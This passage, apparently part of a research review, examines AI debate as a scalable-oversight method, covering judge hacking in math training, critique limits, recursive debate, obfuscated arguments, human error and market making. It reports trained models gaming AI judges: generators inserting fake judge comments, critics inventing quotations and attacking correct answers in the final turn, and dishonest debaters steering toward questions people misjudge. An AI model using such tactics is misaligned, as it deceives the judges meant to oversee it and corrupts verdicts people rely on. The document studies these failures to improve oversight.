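TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts, and FN the right ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and a judge accepts all 75 along with 20 of the 25 wrong ones. The judge is correct 80% of the time but scores only 0.40. The coefficient is useful here because a generator that hacks the judge gets it to accept a growing number of wrong solutions.

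The generator's highest accuracy on problems it hadn't trained on was:

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers, though this was an improvement of only 2 points. The more important difference appeared later in training. Without a critic, the judge became steadily less reliable, and the generator's accuracy fell even as its reward rose. With a critic, neither declined in this way. Nobody could have avoided the decline by stopping training when accuracy peaked, because detecting the peak requires the correct answers.

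The generator without a critic had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

### Is length the problem?

The word limits worked, but the published results don't show that length alone caused the problem. A long critique can contain more objections and more of the bold type and capital letters that the critic used even under the limits. The researchers also limited the generator by requiring it to write its solution in numbered steps, each with a maximum length. That lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline worse.

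Short answers can fool a judge too. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics against several AI judges, with no critic. In one pairing of model and judge, wrong answers that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens (words or pieces of words), and those that didn't averaged 183. In another, the judge accepted a solution whose only mistake was adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Larger judges from the same model family accepted fewer wrong answers, so using a better judge may prevent some errors that limiting the length of answers can't.

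Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that limits on critiques prevent some substantive criticisms and let subtle flaws through. A critic can point out a wrong sum in ten words, but it may need several hundred to explain why a step in a long proof doesn't follow.

More room to argue might not be enough to convince the judge, however. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. The same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so it seems to have had more trouble persuading the judge than finding the truth. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

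### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

Letting the generator reply to the critic did not improve results with the normal judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written answer to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. With this judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed.

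Adding a rebuttal made the weakened judge more reliable. The generator's accuracy rose nearly to the level it had reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. A rebuttal lets the generator expose a bluff, but it also gives the generator the last word and more text, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. The rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations, but the judge focused more on the mathematics once it had them.

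Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, found a similar pattern with programming problems. When the proposer made up to 20 attempts and chose the one most likely to please the judge, it won more often but was right less often. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. They used only ten problems, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

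### One critique may be enough

Elasky and colleagues found almost no benefit from rebuttals. They tested how well a judge could tell whether a stronger model's answer was right, without training any models. The judge could see the whole programming task or visual logic puzzle. A critic from the same model family agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026).

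The table gives the judge's macro-F1, the average of its scores for recognizing right answers and for recognizing wrong answers. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that accepts every answer scores poorly.

| Task and models (debater / judge) | Answer only | Answer, defended by its author | Answer and critique | Answer, critique and rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
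| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Code, Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code, gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code, Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

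In the first paper, rebuttals never raised the score by more than 2 points, and with the weakest judge they lowered it by 5 points in mathematics. In the three pairings where debate helped, individual verdicts were the same with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time.

A single critique raised the judge's score by 7 to 19 points over the answer alone in four of the eight pairings, and changed it by about 2 points or less in the rest. Elasky and colleagues report that debate helped in five pairings, but they compare it with an adviser who defends the answer at length. In mathematics, that defence lowered the judge's score by 7 to 11 points, mostly by making the judge too willing to agree. With the gpt-oss models, this drop accounts for all of debate's advantage, since the judge did just as well with the answer alone as with a debate.

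Adding a second independent adviser didn't close the gap to debate on the programming tasks, so more advocacy didn't make up for the lack of criticism. A second adviser helped more in the debates about hidden stories, where it argued for the other answer.

### Following the critic or checking its claims

In their first five pairings, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when two conditions held. The critic had to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when reading the answer alone, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges did their own checking in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In the other two, judges checked less often once a critic had spoken. The gpt-oss judge checked 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. Both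 conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

Even judges that appeared to check the critic's claims usually agreed with it. With the larger Qwen models on code, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, but Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of debate's benefit probably comes from judges rubber-stamping a better-informed critic. The verdict would then depend heavily on the critic's one short text.

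One commenter objected that this procedure is a grader with extra help instead of a debate, because the critic is free to agree. Elasky and colleagues accept that it isn't adversarial. The lack of an adversary could explain why they found that rebuttals helped so little. Their critic had no incentive to attack a right answer, whereas the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected one.

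### Critics that learned to exploit the judge

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) show how far a critic can take such attacks. They trained a Qwen model to propose and criticize solutions to competition mathematics problems, with a smaller Llama model as the judge. The critic spoke last and was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was correct.

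The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When each side had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer answer. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The same thing happened, more slowly, with a stronger judge. The extra round that helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge ended with the generator, so the value of another turn may depend on who gets it.

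The proposer's solutions nevertheless became more accurate, and with the weaker judge they improved more than in training without a critic. This is possible because the training compares several attempts at the same problem. A judge that accepted 20% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones would reject most correct solutions, but they would still earn twice as much reward on average as wrong ones, so the proposer would learn to produce more of them.

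Whether this is good enough depends on what the debate is for. After training, Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the generator's first answer and discard the critic, so they can tolerate a critic that lies as long as the answers improve. Someone using a debate to decide whether to trust a particular answer needs the verdict to be right.

The word limit may be one reason why the judge held up better in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens (several hundred words) for each piece of text. But the two teams also used different judges and problems, and Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems at the start, which left the critic fewer real mistakes to find. Wells and colleagues' own explanation is that the critic had the last word and no incentive to be honest. Their charts come from a single training run of each kind, so the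 comparison between the teams is only suggestive.

### AI judges as substitutes for people

Training debaters with human judges on this scale would be very expensive. Wells and colleagues ran 512 debates at each training step, so 100 steps would need about 51,000 verdicts. Human judges would take about 8,500 hours to give them at ten minutes each.

Experiments with AI judges can show what debaters learn to do when a judge has a fixed weakness. Some of what the debaters learned would probably work on people too. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were also persuaded by the volume of claims and rarely noticed false ones. A tired judge might start to judge by the number of arguments, as readers did when the exam was ten years away.

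Other tricks probably wouldn't work on people. A person is unlikely to mistake the generator's comments for their own verdict, and would presumably grow suspicious after a dozen critiques in capital letters, whereas an AI judge that never learns reads each one as if it were the first. We can therefore infer little from the 150-word limit about how long a critique people can handle. Researchers could find out fairly easily by giving people the same solutions with critiques of different lengths.

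Kenton and colleagues also point out that their judge and debaters have similar designs and training data. A person supervising a much more capable system might fail in different ways. Brown-Cohen and Kenton nevertheless expect AI models to do most of the judging in future training, because a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens. People would design the rules of the debate and audit the results.

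## Recursive debate, where a human checks one path through the argument

Recursive debate is meant for work too long for any person to read. The debaters narrow their dispute step by step until one small question remains, and a person's answer to that question decides the debate.

### How one question can settle a large claim

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine an AI system, Alice, that has done a social science research project. She claims that one of her statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept this if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. If there are 99 papers, her claim splits into 99 sub-claims, one for each paper, and she says which of them are true. Her opponent, Bob, disputes what she says about one paper. Alice then splits that sub-claim into smaller ones, perhaps about the paper's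 data or calculations, and the process repeats.

If every claim splits into 99 parts, three levels deep, the argument ends in 99 × 99 × 99 = 970,299 small questions. A person who spent a minute on each would need about eight years of full-time work. In a debate, Bob picks one part at each of the three levels, and the person answers only the question he reaches.

Ignoring the other 970,298 questions is safe if Bob chooses well. As in the example of counting primes, if Alice's claim is false, at least one path leads to a false answer that a person can recognize. The original case for debate assumes that Bob always finds such a path.

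### Obfuscated arguments

In practice, Bob may know that a claim is false without knowing where the mistake is. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano drew attention to this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. As Michael and colleagues describe it, a dishonest debater makes a long argument with many steps. Both debaters know that the argument is wrong, but neither can confidently point to the mistaken step.

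For example, suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that she is wrong. Alice argues that nothing divides the number, and splits the range of possible divisors into two halves. Bob has to say which half contains a divisor, and that half is split again. To choose correctly every time, he would have to find the divisor, which would take far longer than any debate. If he guesses, his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, and this argument has about 1,000 splits.

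Bob could show the judge the quick test instead, but most disputes have no such test. Without one, the judge would see Bob challenge a series of steps that all turn out to be fine, as would happen if Alice were right. Ruling against all long arguments wouldn't help, because many honest arguments are long too.

The problem undermines the guarantee that Irving and colleagues gave in 2018, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Li and colleagues credit Barnes with showing that the existing protocols would fail if the debaters were equally powerful but had limited computing power. In such a debate, the verdict depends on which branch Bob happens to try.

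Nobody knows how often this would happen in real debates. Michael and colleagues left the matter to future work on harder questions than theirs. One open research problem listed by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is to build a set of questions on which a dishonest system could use the strategy successfully. Michael and colleagues suggest that debate would still be useful if judges knew when they were unsure. In the experiments so far, judges' confidence has only sometimes predicted their accuracy.

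### Doubly-efficient debate and prover-estimator debate

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which works for debaters with limited computing power and a judge with even less. According to Li and colleagues, it can settle a recursive argument with a single human judgement. But the total work still grows with the size of the whole tree. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, three levels produce 970,299 final questions, which an AI system might manage, and five levels produce about 9.5 billion. The protocol therefore avoids the problem of obfuscated arguments only when the debaters can work through the whole argument, which Li and colleagues say is infeasible in most cases.

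Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, gives Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, still splits the claim. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each sub-claim is to be true instead of naming the false one. Alice then picks an estimate she considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. Irving and colleagues had made a similar suggestion in 2018, that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it.

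Suppose Alice's argument is a chain of 1,000 steps, all of which have to be right. Bob can say each step is 99.9% likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the probability that all of them are right is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Bob has cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the mistake, and if Alice can't find it either, she will struggle to show that any one of his estimates is badly wrong.

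An honest Alice with a chain like this would do no better, because Bob's small doubts about each step would add up in the same way. She has to find an argument whose conclusion holds despite small errors in the estimates. The protocol's guarantee covers only questions for which such stable arguments exist.

Li and colleagues point out two further limits. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a trained debater could still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. The strategy Bob needs to beat a dishonest Alice may also depend in a complicated way on Alice's strategy, which makes it harder to train a debater to find it. AISI describes both protocols, and an earlier one called cross-examination, as insufficient in at least some way.

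### A rule against fragile arguments

Under the protocol that Li and colleagues propose, Bob doesn't need to know anything about where the mistake is. At each level, the debaters do the following:

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. If her answers don't imply the claim under the agreed rule, such as a majority vote, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how easily errors in those answers could overturn the claim. If it is more fragile than a limit set in advance, Alice loses.
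3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, and the debate continues on that one.

After the last level, a person judges the remaining sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers support her, and says that 66 do. If her claim is false, no more than 49 really do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding an error. If Alice says that only 50 papers support her, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

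| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Minimum number of false ones if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 60 | 11 | 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 51% |

If the limit excludes the first row, Alice loses with 50 papers even when she is telling the truth. Li and colleagues consider the limit a natural restriction. They think people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgements at every step yet is highly sensitive to individual pieces of evidence.

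Their measure of fragility is fractional block sensitivity, written *ρ*. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, so that every set of answers whose reversal would overturn the claim has a total weight of at least 1, and *ρ* is the smallest possible sum of the weights of all the sub-claims. With 66 supporting papers, any such set contains at least 17 of them, so each one gets a weight of 1/17, and *ρ* = 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1, and *ρ* = 50.

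Bob picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's claim is false, reversing all her false answers would overturn it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore picks a false answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

The weights can differ. Suppose Alice's claim also requires her own data to be sound. An error in the data could overturn the claim by itself, so this sub-claim gets a weight of 1. With 66 supporting papers, *ρ* rises to about 4.9. Bob then checks the data about 20% of the time and each supporting paper about 1% of the time.

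Some true claims may be fragile however Alice argues for them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of an organizer who wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule violates one of 200 requirements, a random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the violation. The organizer would need 598 random checks for a 95% chance of finding it, so checking all 200 requirements in order would be quicker. The claim that a program has no security holes is similar. For such claims, the protocol saves work only if Alice can find a less fragile argument.

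### 191 questions instead of 970,299

A single run of this protocol usually fails to catch a false claim. Suppose Bob has a 1/4 chance of picking a false sub-claim at each of three levels. He has to pick one at every level, which has probability (1/4)³ = 1/64. Otherwise, the final question may be one that Alice has answered correctly, and she wins. The verdict of one run depends almost entirely on which sub-claims Bob happens to pick.

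The solution is to repeat the debate and accept Alice's claim only if she wins every time. The chance of catching a false claim at least once in *N* runs is 1 − (63/64)ᴺ, which reaches 95% at 191 runs. A person then answers 191 questions instead of 970,299. Each further level multiplies the number of runs by about 4 and the number of final questions by 99. At five levels, the person would answer 3,067 of about 9.5 billion questions.

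Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats the person as a black box, using their judgements without access to how they reach them. With *d* levels and an error rate of *ε*, any such protocol needs at least (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*ᵈ human judgements. For *ρ* = 4, three levels and an error rate of 5%, the minimum is about 58, and the 191 runs are about three times that.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, the new protocol gives a guarantee for every individual question. Each debater also does best by following it honestly, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues say this should make training more stable, but they report no experiments with AI models.

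A simple program could play Bob's part, since he only has to calculate the weights and draw at random. Debaters in the story experiments picked whichever passages would help them win, but here the branch is chosen at random with known probabilities, so repeating the debate steadily reduces the influence of any one draw. Li and colleagues also mention work by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) that removes the opponent in some cases, including calculations that can tolerate a small share of wrong human answers.

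Alice has the harder job because she must find a non-fragile way to split the claim and correctly answer 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, or 297 in every run. When she chooses how to split the claim, she is also selecting arguments, and Bob's random draws don't affect that choice.

### How little of a transcript the judge has to read

Even a debate that ends in one question can leave a very long transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how many bits of it a judge must read, where each bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. For any problem that debate can decide efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

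Their method is a form of cross-examination, in which one debater carries out a whole calculation and the other challenges a single step. Suppose the calculation has 1,048,576 simple steps, each of which combines two earlier results or inputs:

1. Alice writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, this takes 20 bits.
3. The judge reads Bob's 20 bits, Alice's result for that step and the two values that went into it, and checks whether the result follows.

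The judge reads 23 bits out of more than a million, and doubling the length of the calculation adds only one more bit. For a calculation with *s* steps, the judge needs at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge has to read at least about log₂(*n*) of them. Letting the judge choose bits at random doesn't reduce this number much.

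These figures assume all-powerful debaters, so Bob can always find the wrong step. Arguments in which he can't find it are called obfuscated. If Bob could always find the false sub-claims in Alice's literature review, one run would be enough. The other 190 runs are needed because he chooses at random. The number of bits is also a poor guide to how long a person would need, because judging whether a paper supports a claim may require reading the whole paper and knowing the field.

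### A person who sometimes gets the last question wrong

These protocols guarantee a correct verdict only if the person answers the final question correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that formal analyses of debate define the correct answer by human judgement, so within the theory people can't be wrong. In practice, judging a small part of an argument can be difficult. The same paper describes 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

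The more times a debate is repeated, the more likely it is that a judging mistake will make an honest debater lose at least once. Suppose Alice is right about everything, but the person judging wrongly rejects 1% of her final answers at random. Her chance of winning all 191 runs is then 0.99¹⁹¹, or about 15%. If five people judge each final question instead, and each independently makes mistakes 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 questions. Alice then wins all 191 runs 99.8% of the time, though the number of human judgements rises to 955.

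A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most people make. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from AISI, identifies such systematic errors as a weak point of debate.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) explains why a low overall error rate doesn't solve the problem. Suppose people are wrong about only one in a thousand of the questions they normally face. Debaters don't have to ask a normal mix of questions, and a debater trained to win might learn to end every debate on a question that people get wrong. Bob's random draws would not prevent this. Alice could split her claim so that all her false answers are ones people mistakenly believe. Bob would still land on a false answer as often as before, but the person checking it would approve it.

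### Letting a debater overrule the human

Irving proposes an extra rule for debates in which Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob chooses a set of questions on which he considers people unreliable, limited to a small share *ε* of all questions, such as 1%. If the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still holds if any *ε* share of questions are answered wrongly.

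If a person judges each paper in Alice's literature review directly and 66 papers are on her side, her majority would survive if Bob overruled 16 of the person's answers, but not 17. With 50 papers on her side, he would need to overrule just one. Irving's rule, like the one Li and colleagues later proposed, favours arguments with some margin for error.

Bob can't list every possible question, so Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff. During the debate, Cliff says whether each question belongs to the set. The software resets him after every answer so that he can't adapt to what he has already been asked. Asking Cliff a random sample of questions would show whether he rejects too many. But Cliff has to have thought through a great many questions in advance. Irving suspects that the debaters could build him up gradually during the debate, but doesn't know how.

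Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on the post, asked how anyone would choose *ε*, since many questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and more time could sometimes provide better answers. Another option is to raise *ε* until it starts to hold back the AI system's useful work, and then lower it a little. This would set *ε* by how much protection is possible without limiting that work, rather than by how often people are wrong, and Irving concedes that it "isn't amazing".

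Dai also worried that the rule could give Bob too much power. Suppose a machine that can always tell whether a computer program will eventually stop replaces the person, and Alice and Bob are debating whether one particular program stops. Questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of the questions about all possible programs, so Bob could overrule the machine on every relevant question. Alice would then lose even when she was right, unless she could prove her case without the machine.

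This objection depends on which questions count towards the limit. Irving considers counting either the questions that people normally receive or those that trained debaters ask. If the limit applies to the much narrower range of questions that come up in debates on the same subject, Bob can no longer overrule everything relevant. But a dishonest Alice can fill those debates with questions that people get wrong, so that their error rate is no longer below *ε*. Irving does not resolve this in the post, and acknowledges that a low error rate is an assumption in either case.

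### Juries with shared blind spots

A paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) on judge hacking in recursive debate addresses the same weakness. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

In the talk abstract *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) calls juries a partial remedy. They help when jurors' errors are mostly unrelated, but they can amplify an error that jurors share. If seven jurors judge independently and each has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority is right 71% of the time. On a question where a common misconception lowers each juror's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 29% of the time, which is worse than a single juror. A debater who can steer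 the debate has an incentive to look for such questions.

Experiments with juries have so far tested a milder situation, in which debaters argued for fixed statements. Voting on the scientific topics made the jurors' most common prior belief matter more. Voudouris and his co-authors consider it crucial to test juries against the most damaging claims a debater could steer towards.

### Evidence that shares a hidden assumption

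A debate that follows one path can also go wrong even when every human answer is correct. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that research whether the next AI system is safe. Suppose these systems produce ten papers, each with evidence that the new system isn't scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. Together, the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but a much weaker one if all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI systems behave.

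Suppose the odds that the system is scheming start at 1:1 and each paper halves them. Ten independent papers reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. If the papers instead share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and provide no evidence if it is wrong, the probability is about 5%, roughly fifty times higher.

A person who follows one path reads only one of the ten papers, so they cannot notice what it shares with the others. Comparing papers two at a time might not be enough either, because Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be connected even when no two of them are. Ten papers form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more. Some connections are easy to find, such as two papers using the same technique. Others are harder to find, such as those that come from AI systems with the same training or human reviewers with the same biases.

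In Alice's literature review, the debaters agree in advance on a majority rule that counts every paper as a separate piece of evidence. If 66 papers draw on the same unrepresentative survey, a reader may find nothing wrong with any one of them, yet together they provide little more evidence than one paper. Alice and Bob could add a sub-claim that the papers are independent, but a person would then have to judge that claim, which may be no easier than judging the original question.

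Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing protocols can't yet handle connected evidence of this kind well. They also doubt that splitting a claim always produces easy questions. For example, someone assessing the new system might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a different AI model is, and experts could disagree about that. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say nobody knows how often this is true in safety research.

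Using fewer papers would make the connections between them easier to see. An AI system could choose the most important ones, but the people relying on the assessment would then have to trust its choice.

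## Measures that could make verdicts depend less on the selection

Random checks make a recursive debate depend less on which branch the debaters follow. In an ordinary debate the debaters choose what to say, so other measures are necessary. Researchers have used or proposed several, but few have solid evidence from human judges:

| Measure | What it addresses | Evidence from human judges |
|---|---|---|
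| Swap the order, or have both sides write at once | Order | In use, benefit unknown |
| Hold several debates on each question | All four kinds of selection, if the debates differ | Higher accuracy, cause unclear |
| Argue until no argument changes the verdict (market making) | Missing arguments | None |
| Show a list or map of all the arguments | Missing arguments, order | Indirect |
| Give judges a checklist or training | Missing arguments, misleading length | Indirect and mixed |
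| Let judges abstain when unsure | Close verdicts of any kind | Mixed |
| Have the AI systems narrow their disagreement first | Number of arguments, branch | None |

### Swapped orders and simultaneous turns

The easiest measure is to vary who goes first. In the detective debates that Liu and colleagues ran, judges were right 63% of the time when the true side opened and 41% when it spoke second. The experimenter can't deliberately put the true side first without knowing the answer, but can randomize the order or show each order to half the judges. If order caused the whole gap, average accuracy with either method would be (63 + 41) / 2 = 52%. This keeps either side from consistently benefiting from going first, but it gives the judges no new information.

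Judging both orders requires twice as many verdicts as picking one order at random and gives the same average accuracy. The extra verdict is useful mainly for identifying questions where the outcome depends on order. If two people judge independently, one in each order, both will be right 26% of the time and both wrong 22% of the time. Keeping only the verdicts on which they agree raises accuracy from 52% to 54% but leaves more than half of the questions undecided.

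*Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of AI models that compare pairs of answers, explains how to interpret such reversals. If a judge has a stable preference and picks the preferred answer with probability *p* each time, swapping the order changes the choice with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. If a judge ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability *q*, swapping changes the choice with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is at least one half. A judge who reverses more than half the time is therefore probably following position. One Gemma model appeared to choose the first answer about 88% of the time, which implies a reversal rate of 79%. Swapping cancels this bias but leaves little information about the answers.

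Changing the order of the parties can also reverse verdicts when a judge has no overall preference for whichever party comes first or second. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), AI models judged legal disputes, and reversing the order changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sided with the first party 44% of the time, not significantly different from half, yet 18% of its verdicts reversed. Checking that the first and second parties win about equally often is therefore not enough to show that order doesn't affect individual verdicts.

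Speaking order mattered much less in *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), in which AI models debated whether texts were relevant to search queries. In 654 of 676 cases where the models reached agreement, the label stayed the same when the other side spoke first. The labels were about 94% to 95% accurate in both orders, so probably few of the cases were close.

Swapping the order of finished statements works only if neither side has replied to the other within the round, as in the debates on scientific topics. If debaters take turns, the second statement answers the first, so changing the order means rerunning the whole debate with the other side opening.

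Simultaneous turns also keep one side from setting the topic before the other has spoken. But neither debater can answer the other's latest point until the next round, which is why simultaneous speakers did worse than alternating ones under the best rules in Glazer and Rubinstein's model. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous opening statements but did not test how much they helped.

### Several debates on one question

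A new debate on the same question can bring out different arguments, in a different order and along a different branch. Suppose each debate leads to the right verdict 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority verdict of five debates is then right 68% of the time:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

If the same 40% of questions mislead the judge in every debate, repetition changes nothing. The last column of the table describes a third possibility, in which half of the questions have an 80% chance of a right verdict and the other half only 40%:

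| Debates per question | 60% chance on every question | The same questions always mislead | 80% chance on half, 40% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 60% | 62% |
| 5 | 68% | 60% | 63% |
| 11 | 75% | 60% | 62% |
| 25 | 85% | 60% | 58% |

In the last column, accuracy rises at first because it improves quickly on the easier questions, then falls as the majority becomes wrong more often on the harder ones. More debates would still make the verdicts more stable, so stability alone doesn't show that they are right.

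Combining votes can make a verdict depend less on the selection of arguments only if each vote comes from a new debate. The juries on the scientific topics combined people who had read the same transcript, and adding jurors cannot restore an argument the transcript left out. The verdicts that Khan and colleagues combined came from different debates but also from different judges, so the new judges may have raised accuracy as much as the new arguments did.

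Five debates take about five times as much work as one, but stopping once three verdicts agree would reduce the average to about four debates in the 60% example. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a similar shortcut outside debate, in which a person and an AI model judge a case independently and a second person decides only if they disagree. They applied this rule to more than 41,000 recorded human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The rule was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, and it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

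The rule did well because the AI was usually right. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Across all cases where the AI was wrong, the rule was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice. Many of the same cases seem to mislead both people and AI models. Repeated debates could have the same weakness, especially if copies of one model write all of them and all miss the same argument.

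### Market making

Evan Hubinger proposed a method that aims for a verdict no further argument would change. For a yes-or-no question, Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) describes the following procedure:

1. A model called the market maker predicts how likely a person is to answer yes once the arguments are over.
2. A second model, the adversary, writes the argument that would move the person furthest from that prediction.
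3. The market maker takes the new argument into account and predicts again. This repeats until its predictions stop changing.
4. The person reads all the arguments and answers. Training uses the answer to improve the market maker's predictions.

After training, people keep the market maker and discard the adversary. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) classifies the method as a variant of debate.

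The name comes from prediction markets. Suppose a share costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the traveller ends up choosing Bali. A trader with an argument that would raise the chance to 80% can buy shares, make the argument and expect 80 cents back for every 50 spent. If the price is already 80 cents, the trader gains nothing by making the argument. A stable price therefore suggests that no remaining argument would change the traveller's mind, including arguments that nobody has made. Hubinger expects the result to reflect all potentially convincing arguments, whereas a debate reflects the best case for only two answers.

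Hubinger acknowledges that a verdict can be stable and wrong if people find a false argument more convincing than its rebuttal. Hubinger's partial solution is a form of cross-examination that lets the adversary question a saved copy of its earlier self and rewards it for exposing its own lies. According to AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research problems, researchers proposed cross-examination in 2020 after debaters in human experiments won by using ambiguous language. AISI asks whether anyone can replicate the benefits of cross-examination with people, which is difficult because human debaters have no saved copies to question.

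Some judges might never settle. If a judge follows the belief-adjustment model and keeps hearing new arguments of strength 0.6 from alternating sides, the judge's belief ends up swinging between 0.29 and 0.71, and the verdict depends on when the arguments stop. The adversary also has to care only about its next argument, because otherwise it could spread its information over many small arguments and collect a reward for each.

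A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that market making can require much longer arguments than debate. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. In a debate, the two sides can narrow their dispute to a single addition in about ten steps. In market making, the judge has to reach the sum from the arguments alone, which takes about a thousand additions. Market making would thus replace a small selection of arguments with more than a person could read.

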